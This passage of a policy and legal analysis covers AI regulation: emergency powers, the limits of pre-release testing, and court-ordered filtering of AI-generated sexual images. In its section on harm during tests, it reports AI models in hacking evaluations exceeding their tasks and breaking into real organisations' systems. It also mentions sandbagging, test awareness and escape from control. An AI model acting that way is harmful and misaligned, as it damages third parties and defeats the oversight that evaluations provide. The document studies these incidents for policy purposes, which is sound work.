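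The bill provides no comparable power for less urgent dangers. If an assessor found a model's safeguards inadequate but did not think catastrophe imminent, the developer could reject the recommended corrections and keep the model on sale. The bill does include one automatic bar, which prohibits large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model without a current registration. But the registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety, and the fine is only $10,000 a day.

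### Europe's powers and their use

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with the law, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, without waiting for a catastrophe to be imminent. If its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the Union, it can also ask for measures to reduce the risk. It may begin with a formal dialogue and make the developer's promises binding. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

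The $1.5 billion fine in the last section's example equals 150 days of the FRONTIER Act's $10 million daily penalty. The European power is therefore strong, but its effect depends on how willing the Commission is to use it. Unlike the Secretary's orders, a Commission request carries no threat of prison.

The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and has not publicly ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's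 powers.

Even if these investigations go ahead, they will be a poor guide to how the Commission would treat a dangerous release, because they concern incidents that have already happened. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Commission has also said it will focus on whether companies that signed the code of practice follow it, and that signatories can expect "increased trust". This is a reasonable use of limited staff, but a signatory's model could be dangerous even if the company followed the code.

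### How "imminent" makes the power reactive

Requiring the risk to be imminent can undo much of the benefit of testing early. In ordinary legal language, an imminent harm is about to happen. When the eight biologists succeed, no member of the public has the model yet and nobody knows of a planned attack. Even after release, someone might need a year to obtain materials and make the virus. A judge could reasonably conclude that the danger was grave but not imminent.

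Evidence that the danger was imminent would typically appear later, for example when police discovered a group using the model to make a pathogen. By then the government would be responding to a known threat, much as a social network responds to a report of Anna's picture. The law would require the developer to look for danger before release, but officials could act only when the danger was close. This limit is particularly unhelpful for a model whose weights anyone can download, because officials cannot retrieve the copies.

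The FRONTIER Act's wording leaves some room for earlier action. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. Read literally, this requires the chance to exist now but allows the disaster to be a long way off, so the biology result might be enough on the day of the test. A developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" add almost nothing, since nearly every catastrophic risk in a finished model is already present. It is unclear which reading a court would prefer. Anthropic's bill requires a risk to be both foreseeable and imminent, so a court is more likely to read it narrowly, as requiring the disaster to be near.

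Without some such limit, an official could justify blocking almost any frontier model by pointing to a small chance of an enormous disaster. The "significant risk" test in Anthropic's June framework is one alternative, especially if the finding has to come from an evaluator. Congress could also treat a danger as imminent if releasing the model would make the harm impossible to prevent afterwards. That would focus the power on the moment of release and give officials little excuse to block a model that its developer could easily withdraw.

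### What holding a model back buys

A delay is most useful when it gives somebody time to fix a particular problem. The developer in the biology example might need a month to build a filter that blocks requests about dangerous viruses. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a few weeks could let companies repair the flaws it has found before criminals can use the model. A longer delay has little benefit once the fix is ready.

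The value of a hold also depends on competitors. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model two weeks into a six-week hold, the hold prevents about two weeks of harm, and the benefit in the earlier cost test shrinks. An order against one American developer would not affect a similar model from another country.

Anthropic's recent decision gives an idea of how much general delay a single company can achieve. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, so this delay comes well before any release. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier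 model for research on AI capabilities.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model, and nobody can check it against what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. But a small effect is plausible, since other developers are still training models and Anthropic's researchers are still working.

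The estimate leaves out what the company might do with the time. If six weeks of security work prevents the theft of the next model's weights, the pause could be worth far more than three days. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This resembles an emergency order with a stated condition for lifting it, except that Anthropic sets the condition and decides when it has been met.

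## How well tests before release predict harm

A developer, official or judge deciding whether to hold a model back usually has to rely on a test. In the biology example, the company counts how many of its twenty biologists get substantial help with a dangerous virus. But the public cares whether anybody will make the virus and spread it, and a lot has to happen between getting that help and an outbreak.

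First, the score has to reflect what the model can do. It may not if the biologists wrote poor prompts, had too little time or were an unlucky sample. If the model would substantially help 30 per cent of all biologists, about 24 per cent of random groups of twenty would still include four or fewer biologists it would help that much, and in those cases the company's rule would let it release the model.

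Next, someone who wants to do harm has to be able to use the model's ability, unless an AI agent uses it without being asked. A biologist knows what to ask and may notice a wrong answer, while a beginner may do neither. Finally, the attempt has to cause damage, which depends on whether the person can get the materials, whether the developer's filters block the requests and whether the police notice in time. So a model with a high test score may do little harm, and one with a low score may do a lot once somebody finds a better way to use it.

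### Novices in a real laboratory

Novices do much better on computer-based biology tasks when they have help from an AI model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they answered about 5 per cent of the questions correctly without a model and over 17 per cent with one. The two groups scored about the same on only one of the question sets, which covered virology.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to complete five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with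 safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help most with growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

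The participants' records suggest why the benefit was smaller than in the computer tests. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices would have struggled to catch these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology questions overstate what beginners can do in the lab, but much weaker evidence that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for far higher completion rates, and because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A regulator who treated "no significant difference" as a pass would therefore miss an effect of that size nearly two times in three. Hong and colleagues caution against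 using the result as a worst-case estimate, since a skilled group might get far more out of a model than untrained students did.

The models have also changed. Participants started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was assessing Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had since seen "concerning results" in its own trials of how much models help with biology, and had blocked possible attempts at misuse. Amodei was defending the company's record, but newer models may well help more. A law could require a new laboratory trial for every model, but each trial would delay a release by at least two months.

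### Attacks on simulated networks

Tests of hacking are closer to the harm they are meant to predict than tests of tasks that require manual skill, because a simulated company network can run the same software as a real one. If a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, the user's skill matters much less.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds such networks and calls them cyber ranges. An early one, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. AISI estimates the attack would take a human 20 hours. A later range, Zero Energy, is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and deliberately left no way in.

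| Model | Simulated network | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

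AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) attributes the models' success to attack paths that the institute had not intentionally put in the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These are strong results about ability, but AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public version, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test does not show that a member of the public could use the released product to break into a real company.

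Another test of GPT-6 Astra gave more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on challenges involving real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of those rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the top category, "Elite". An official who saw only the British result could reasonably disagree with one who saw only Irregular's about how dangerous the model was.

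The table also shows how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its successors always did. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Results can also change without a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. That rise could be luck, but the later version also solved a network that no earlier model had solved. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A rule that requires one test per release could easily miss such a change.

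In July, David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that testers were "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Zero Energy is more realistic than those benchmarks, but a test can't measure the limit of a model's abilities if the model passes it every time.

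### A low risk, for the wrong reason

Developers combine many tests into an overall judgement, and an outsider can check whether the evidence supports it. In August 2026, in a periodic report on its models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that they would misuse their access to an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". It cited recent break-ins by its models as the reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

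METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

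A model's limited ability is a good reason to call it safe, but that reason weakens as models become more capable. Once it no longer applies, the company will have to rely on the methods that METR doubts.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed it, though the company removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the same kind of risk. A regulator who received only the ratings would not have learned of these doubts.

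Testing for misalignment is especially hard because the model may notice the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model could behave well only when it thinks somebody is watching. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on existing benchmarks.

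Better access to models would help with some of these problems. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, notes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance in OpenAI's o3 model without seeing its internal reasoning. Under the European Commission's draft rules of March 2026, its testers could examine a model's weights, and the Commission could order the developer to turn off logging that could track the tests. Uuk, who works for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, also wants longer tests, and tests of each model with and without its safeguards.

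### Harm during the test

Most duties in laws on frontier models take effect by the time a model is released. Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during model tests. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test, and Anthropic and AISI had similar failures.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. At least two of the cases involved unreleased models. One was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, and SiliconANGLE reports that another case also involved an unreleased model.

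Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August. It had first searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases, but that search missed some tests that also had internet access. The company might never have looked further without these first discoveries. It then scanned roughly 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no further cases as serious.

In AISI's own incident, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as a real attacker would have, and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter internet controls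 and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

The usual safeguards against hacking were off in all these tests, because testers want to know the most a model can do. A test of dangerous abilities can therefore be riskier than ordinary use, unless the environment contains the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In Anthropic's four cases, the models also discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real. They behaved badly partly because they mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers had worried about models that behave better when they recognise a test.

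A duty that begins at release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, and a duty to test more could increase it. The law would also have to govern how companies run the tests, including what the model can access and who monitors it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes that developers can draw a clear boundary around a system at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable after that. The break-ins suggest that this boundary can fail before deployment.

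### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

The lawyers who think the Commission cannot act on these break-ins rely on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. If they are right, a company could run badly contained tests on an unreleased model for months without breaching the Act.

There is a good argument that the exemption does not apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions and the models did attack real systems. A company would reply that the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and that the company had intended to run a simulation but lost control of it. A tester that deliberately connected a model to the internet would find this harder to argue.

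The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so it offers little protection for tests of a model that customers already use. Another provision requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. That duty would make little sense if everything that happens during development were ignored. But the Commission may not be able to apply the provision to a developer until the particular model is on the market.

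No court has settled the question, but the Commission will probably have to take a position if it opens its reported investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the exemption applies, the companies would have to obey other European law, including data protection law and the laws that make unauthorised access to computer systems a crime throughout the Union. But those laws mostly deal with a break-in after it has happened.

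### What an imperfect test can justify

Defenders of testing can accept nearly all of this, because they need a test only to show when a developer should take more care, not to predict an attack. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. It reported that, in its own tests of attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

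Those safeguards are also imperfect. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky, so a persistent attacker might do better or worse.

A test that is too crude to justify holding back a model may still be good enough to justify adding safeguards, because false alarms then cost less. In the earlier calculation, each false alarm held back a safe model at a cost of $200 million, so a test had to catch about half of the dangerous releases to be worth running. Suppose a company responds to an alarm by adding filters instead. If the filters cost $20 million when the alarm is false and prevent half of the lasting harm when it is true, the test has to catch only about 28 per cent of the dangerous releases.

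Test results also help investigators understand later incidents. If criminals used the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a hospital's network next year, investigators would already know that the model could attack a hardened network with its safeguards off, so they could concentrate on how the criminals got past the safeguards. If the model had failed to attack such a network in every test, they would have to ask what the testers had missed. This works only if testers record which version they tested and under what conditions, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

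Test results from before a release are useful as a baseline only if investigators hear about later incidents. Under a reporting duty as narrow as California's, a regulator could have detailed test results but no incident reports to compare them with.

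## Orders and laws that require filtering in advance

A filtering order is a court order or law that requires a provider to detect and block a class of material before other people see it. Unlike the few tests a developer runs before release, a filter checks each prompt, picture or post for as long as the service runs. Laws on frontier models mostly leave developers to choose their own filters, but courts and legislators have required more for sexual images of real people, where even a fast response often comes too late.

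### An advertisement removed within the hour

On 1 August 2018, someone posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-ads site run by Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it and left it up.

Russmedia had done everything that notice and action requires. A Romanian court still ordered it to pay the woman €7,000, a second court reversed that because it saw the company as a mere host, and a third asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret European law. The Court answered on 2 December 2025. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), describes what the operator of such a marketplace must do:

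- Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, a legal category that includes information about a person's sex life.
- It must check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe and, if not, whether that person has explicitly consented.
- It must refuse the advertisement if there is no consent, unless another exception in data protection law applies.
- It must take technical and organisational measures to stop other sites from unlawfully copying such advertisements.

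The facts favour prevention, because little of the harm could be undone even after a very fast response. An identity check might have stopped the anonymous advertiser, who was not the woman in the photographs.

### Why the hosting exemption did not help

The Court found that the e-Commerce Directive's protection for hosts was irrelevant because the woman's claim concerned data protection. Woods (2025) explains the reasoning in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*. The advertisement contained personal data, and a claim about someone's sex life is sensitive data even if it is false. Putting that data on a web page counts as processing it. Russmedia was therefore responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if it was a "controller", meaning someone who helps decide why and how the data is processed.

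The Court held that Russmedia was a controller together with the unknown advertiser. Russmedia's terms of use let it copy, modify and pass on what users posted, it set the parameters for showing the advertisements, and it allowed people to post anonymously. The directive excluded questions covered by data protection law, so its exemption could not reduce Russmedia's duties under the GDPR.

The finding that Russmedia was a controller is the most contested step, and the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had reached a different conclusion. Keller (2026), a platform-law scholar and former Google lawyer, describes the site's terms as fairly generic in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* and notes that Russmedia did not file a brief with the Court. The Court had earlier allowed YouTube to keep its protection as a host even though YouTube sorts and recommends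 videos. The two rulings do not strictly conflict, because the Russmedia ruling concerned who controls personal data and the YouTube ruling concerned whether a host is neutral. But a site that organises its users' posts in the ordinary way can now be a controller of personal data and still count as a neutral host under hosting law.

### The charge of general monitoring

The Court used to enforce the EU's general monitoring ban strictly. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), it rejected an order that would have made a social network filter all its users' files for pirated music and films. It was more permissive in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019). After an Austrian politician won a case over an insulting post, the Court held that a judge could order Facebook to remove identical posts, and posts with essentially the same message, as long as Facebook did not have to assess each one independently.

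By that standard, the duty in Russmedia looks like general monitoring. The site must examine every advertisement to find the ones that contain sensitive data, and nobody gives it a list to compare them with. It has to decide whether a photograph and a few lines of text imply something about a real person's sex life, health or religion. In *A General Obligation to Monitor* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Erik Tuchtfeld argues that platforms will have to install comprehensive filters and will block lawful posts when in doubt. Keller agrees that the duty would count as general monitoring under the Court's earlier cases.

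The Court said that the GDPR duties could not be classified as general monitoring, but did not explain why. One possible defence is that the site has to look only for a particular class of data, not for every kind of illegality. This is weak, because the Netlog filter also looked for only one kind of illegality. A second is that a site might comply without scanning posts, for example by making everyone who uses an adult section prove their identity. Woods is unsure whether such alternatives exist, and notes that identity checks could make anonymity hard to keep. A site that avoided scanning in this way would have to collect its users' identities, which is an odd result for a data protection law.

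### The conditions for copyright filters

The Court had already approved one filtering law, with conditions. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes services such as YouTube liable for their users' infringements unless, among other things, they make "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the Court to annul the filtering requirement as a violation of free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that large services would in practice have to use automatic filters, and that this restricted expression. It upheld the law because of the safeguards attached to it:

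- Copyright owners have to supply the information about their works, and a service does not have to block material if it would need to assess the legality of the material independently.
- A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones is incompatible with freedom of expression.
- Users keep the right to quote, criticise and parody.
- A user whose upload the service blocks can complain, and the service must handle the complaint quickly and have a person review the decision.

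If Anna reports the fake nude and the network then blocks the same file, she has identified the item and software can recognise it. A duty to block every fake nude would be harder to reconcile with the conditions, because the filter would have to tell Anna's picture from one that an adult performer had chosen to post, and the image itself does not show whether the person consented.

Russmedia imposes its duty without any of these safeguards. Tuchtfeld counts 41 paragraphs in which the Court examined the copyright filter, but none in which it examined the filtering that Russmedia requires. Keller adds that data protection authorities and courts have generally barred search engines from telling publishers about removals under the GDPR, at least in "right to be forgotten" cases. If the same rule applied to platforms, a person whose lawful post was removed might lose the notice and appeal that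 the DSA guarantees.

### How far Russmedia reaches

The ruling may be narrower than its critics fear. The Court said that the right measures depend on the context and on how likely and severe the risks are, so a site for used tractors may have to do less than one with a section for sexual services. Woods also points out that a site has to try to prevent copying, but is not automatically in breach whenever somebody copies an advertisement. A law firm warned on LexBlog against drawing broad conclusions from a severe breach of privacy on one marketplace.

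The ruling's reach may also be limited because the Court decided the case under the old directive. That directive excluded data protection questions, while the DSA, which replaced the relevant provisions, applies only "without prejudice" to the GDPR. A court could read this as giving the two laws equal rank and look for a way to apply both. Keller includes this argument in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (2026), but none of the seven entirely convinces her. The Court's reasoning does not depend on the posts being advertisements, and ordinary social networks know that some users post sensitive information about others.

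An early test could come from Germany, where Renate Künast, a former minister, has spent years trying to make Facebook stop users from reposting a false quotation attributed to her. The Federal Court of Justice paused her case to wait for the ruling in Russmedia. For now, platforms' lawyers may not care which reading is right. Keller expects many platforms to filter more and settle claims to avoid becoming the next test case, and the largest ones already have systems they can adapt.

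### Grok and the Amsterdam order

In the next important case, the company's own software made the images, whereas the operator of the Romanian site had published somebody else's advertisement. On 29 December 2025 xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, a feature for editing pictures on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the first 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. "Sexualised" is a wider category than "nude", but even a small fraction of 3 million would mean many victims.

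Regulators in Brussels, Dublin and London opened investigations, but Offlimits, a Dutch centre that deals with online sexual abuse, thought they were moving too slowly. It sent xAI and X a formal notice on 4 February 2026 and later that month began summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a judge can give a provisional ruling. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the case.

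At the hearing on 12 March, xAI's lawyers said that strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January and denied that Grok could still make such images. They also argued that nobody can technically guarantee complete prevention, and that any liability lay with the users who typed the prompts. But on 9 March, the day the companies sent Offlimits a categorical denial, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person and Grok produced a sexualised video without checking whether the person consented.

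The court ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. It held that the video raised "reasonable doubt" about the companies' assurances, and noted that xAI claimed both that the images were now impossible and that no one could promise this. It also rejected the argument about users, reasoning that xAI designed Grok and controls what it can do, so xAI is the right party to prevent the images whether or not users are also liable. Like Russmedia, xAI counted as a controller under the GDPR.

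The court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands, wholly or partly, without their explicit consent. It also banned the production and distribution of child sexual abuse material there. Two X companies may not offer Grok on the platform while the violations continue, although the order against the American one is narrower. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 per day of non-compliance. PPC Land (2026) reports that the €10 million cap applies to each company separately, so together they could owe up to €30 million.

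The order protects only Dutch residents, but its practical effect is wider. A user in Canada can upload a photograph of a Utrecht resident, and Grok has no information about where the person in a photograph lives. Offlimits (2026), the winning side, therefore says that xAI may not offer the undressing function anywhere in the world. That is one party's reading, but it is hard to see how xAI could keep the function elsewhere and be sure of obeying the order.

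### Who has to prove what

A claimant normally has to prove that a defendant is breaking the law and will continue to do so. In this case, the companies in effect had to prove that their filter worked. Offlimits had evidence that one forbidden kind of output was still possible, and that was enough for the court to hold the remaining uncertainty against the companies. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) reports that they lost because they had not demonstrated that their measures were effective.

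It makes sense to place the burden on xAI, which has Grok's logs, its own test results and the ability to run a million prompts overnight. Offlimits can only enter prompts and look at the results, so it could almost never win if it had to prove how often the filter fails. The court was also giving an urgent interim ruling and did not have to settle every question of fact.

But xAI was right that filtering could not guarantee prevention. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts. Somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden image. A patient tester can therefore cast doubt on almost any filter, even one that prevents nearly all of the harm. The only sure way to comply is to stop Grok from editing photographs of people, or at least from changing their clothes, and many people have harmless reasons to make such edits.

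An order like this also discourages honesty about error rates. If xAI had told the court that its filter failed once in 1,000 attempts and shown how it measured this, it would probably have been more believable than it was with its flat denial, but it would also have admitted that Grok still produced what Offlimits wanted banned. The daily penalty can be the same whether one image gets through or 10,000 do, so it gives a company that expects some failures little reason to reduce them.

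Under the EU's 2026 ban on nudification tools, by contrast, a company with adequate safeguards is not automatically in breach when an image gets through. It still has to produce evidence, but evidence of a low failure rate would help its case. The Amsterdam order is separate and rests partly on the GDPR, so a company could comply with the AI Act and still owe a daily penalty.

### Minnesota bans the tool

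Minnesota passed the first American ban on nudification tools in the spring of 2026, with 197 legislators in favour and one against. From 1 August it forbade website operators, software developers and others to let users "nudify" an image. This means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to an identifiable individual. Fines go up to $500,000, and TechSpot reports that the state can impose one for each unlawful access or download.

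Legislators had heard from three women whose pictures the same man had altered. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes one of them in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She testified that a friend of over 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and made pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. According to material given to the legislature, more than half of victims do not know who made the images. A victim who cannot identify the maker can sue only the company that supplied the tool, and if she does not know the image exists, she cannot ask a platform to remove it.

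#### Where the case stands

Courts have both allowed Minnesota to enforce the law and blocked it from doing so. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September the same judge, Donovan Frank, refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued. He found that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the public interest favoured the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law was constitutional and called that question complex, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app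 law over xAI objection* (2026).

xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted an injunction that lasts while the appeal is pending, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). No later ruling had been reported by early December.

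The law therefore still exists, but the state cannot currently enforce it against xAI. Other companies may not be protected, because according to the court record xAI asked the district court to bar enforcement only "against xAI", and since 2025 the Supreme Court has discouraged federal judges from granting relief to anyone but the parties to a case. The law also lets victims sue for damages, and an injunction against the attorney general, the only defendant, would not normally stop those suits.

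The October order is weak evidence of who will win. An appeals court considers the strength of the constitutional claim, the harm to each side and the public interest, and nobody outside the court knows which of these persuaded the judges. The order is still somewhat encouraging for xAI. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI also delayed, but for less time, and it got an injunction.

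### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects far more than political argument, and courts generally treat images as speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most laws fail this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny and survives if it serves a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The outcome of the Minnesota case may depend on which test applies.

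xAI accepts that the state probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and sharing nudes of others without consent. Its complaint, quoted by MPR News (2026), argues that the law also punishes AI platforms for helping with "a substantial amount of protected speech". As examples, it included satirical pictures of President Trump and of Elon Musk in scant clothing. These examples are less far-fetched than they sound. Minnesota's definition of an intimate part, borrowed from its law on sexual offences, includes the buttocks and inner thigh, so a realistic edit that puts a politician in swimming trunks might count. The definition of "nudify" does not mention consent either.

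The state replies that the law regulates a tool. It compares nudification software with lock picks, whose sale has nothing to do with expression even if a burglar uses them to get into a bookshop. It adds that xAI's own speech is not at stake, because users write the prompts. It also says xAI cannot argue on behalf of users who want to make nudes, since the company bans and sues such users. Because xAI challenges the whole law before anybody has enforced it, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

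The last argument is probably the state's best. If Grok really made millions of sexualised images in 11 days, a handful of satirical pictures will seem minor by comparison, and a picture that is obviously a joke is not realistic enough to fall under the law. The lock-pick comparison is less convincing, because nobody can tell whether Grok has broken this law without looking at what the picture shows. A legislature could weaken xAI's case by adding an exception for consent and limiting the definition to nudity.

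*Smith v. California* (1959) also bears on any American filtering law. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished possessing an obscene book for sale, even if the seller did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that under such a rule sellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. In the United States, requiring knowledge before imposing liability is therefore partly a constitutional safeguard, as well as a concession to internet companies. If courts read Minnesota's law as fining a company for every image that gets past a careful filter, xAI can compare itself with the bookseller. Minnesota can answer that Grok, unlike a bookseller, creates the material.

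Section 230 would probably block a state law that required social networks to filter their users' posts, but it is unsettled whether the statute also covers an image that a company's own model makes at a user's request.

### When scanning becomes a government search

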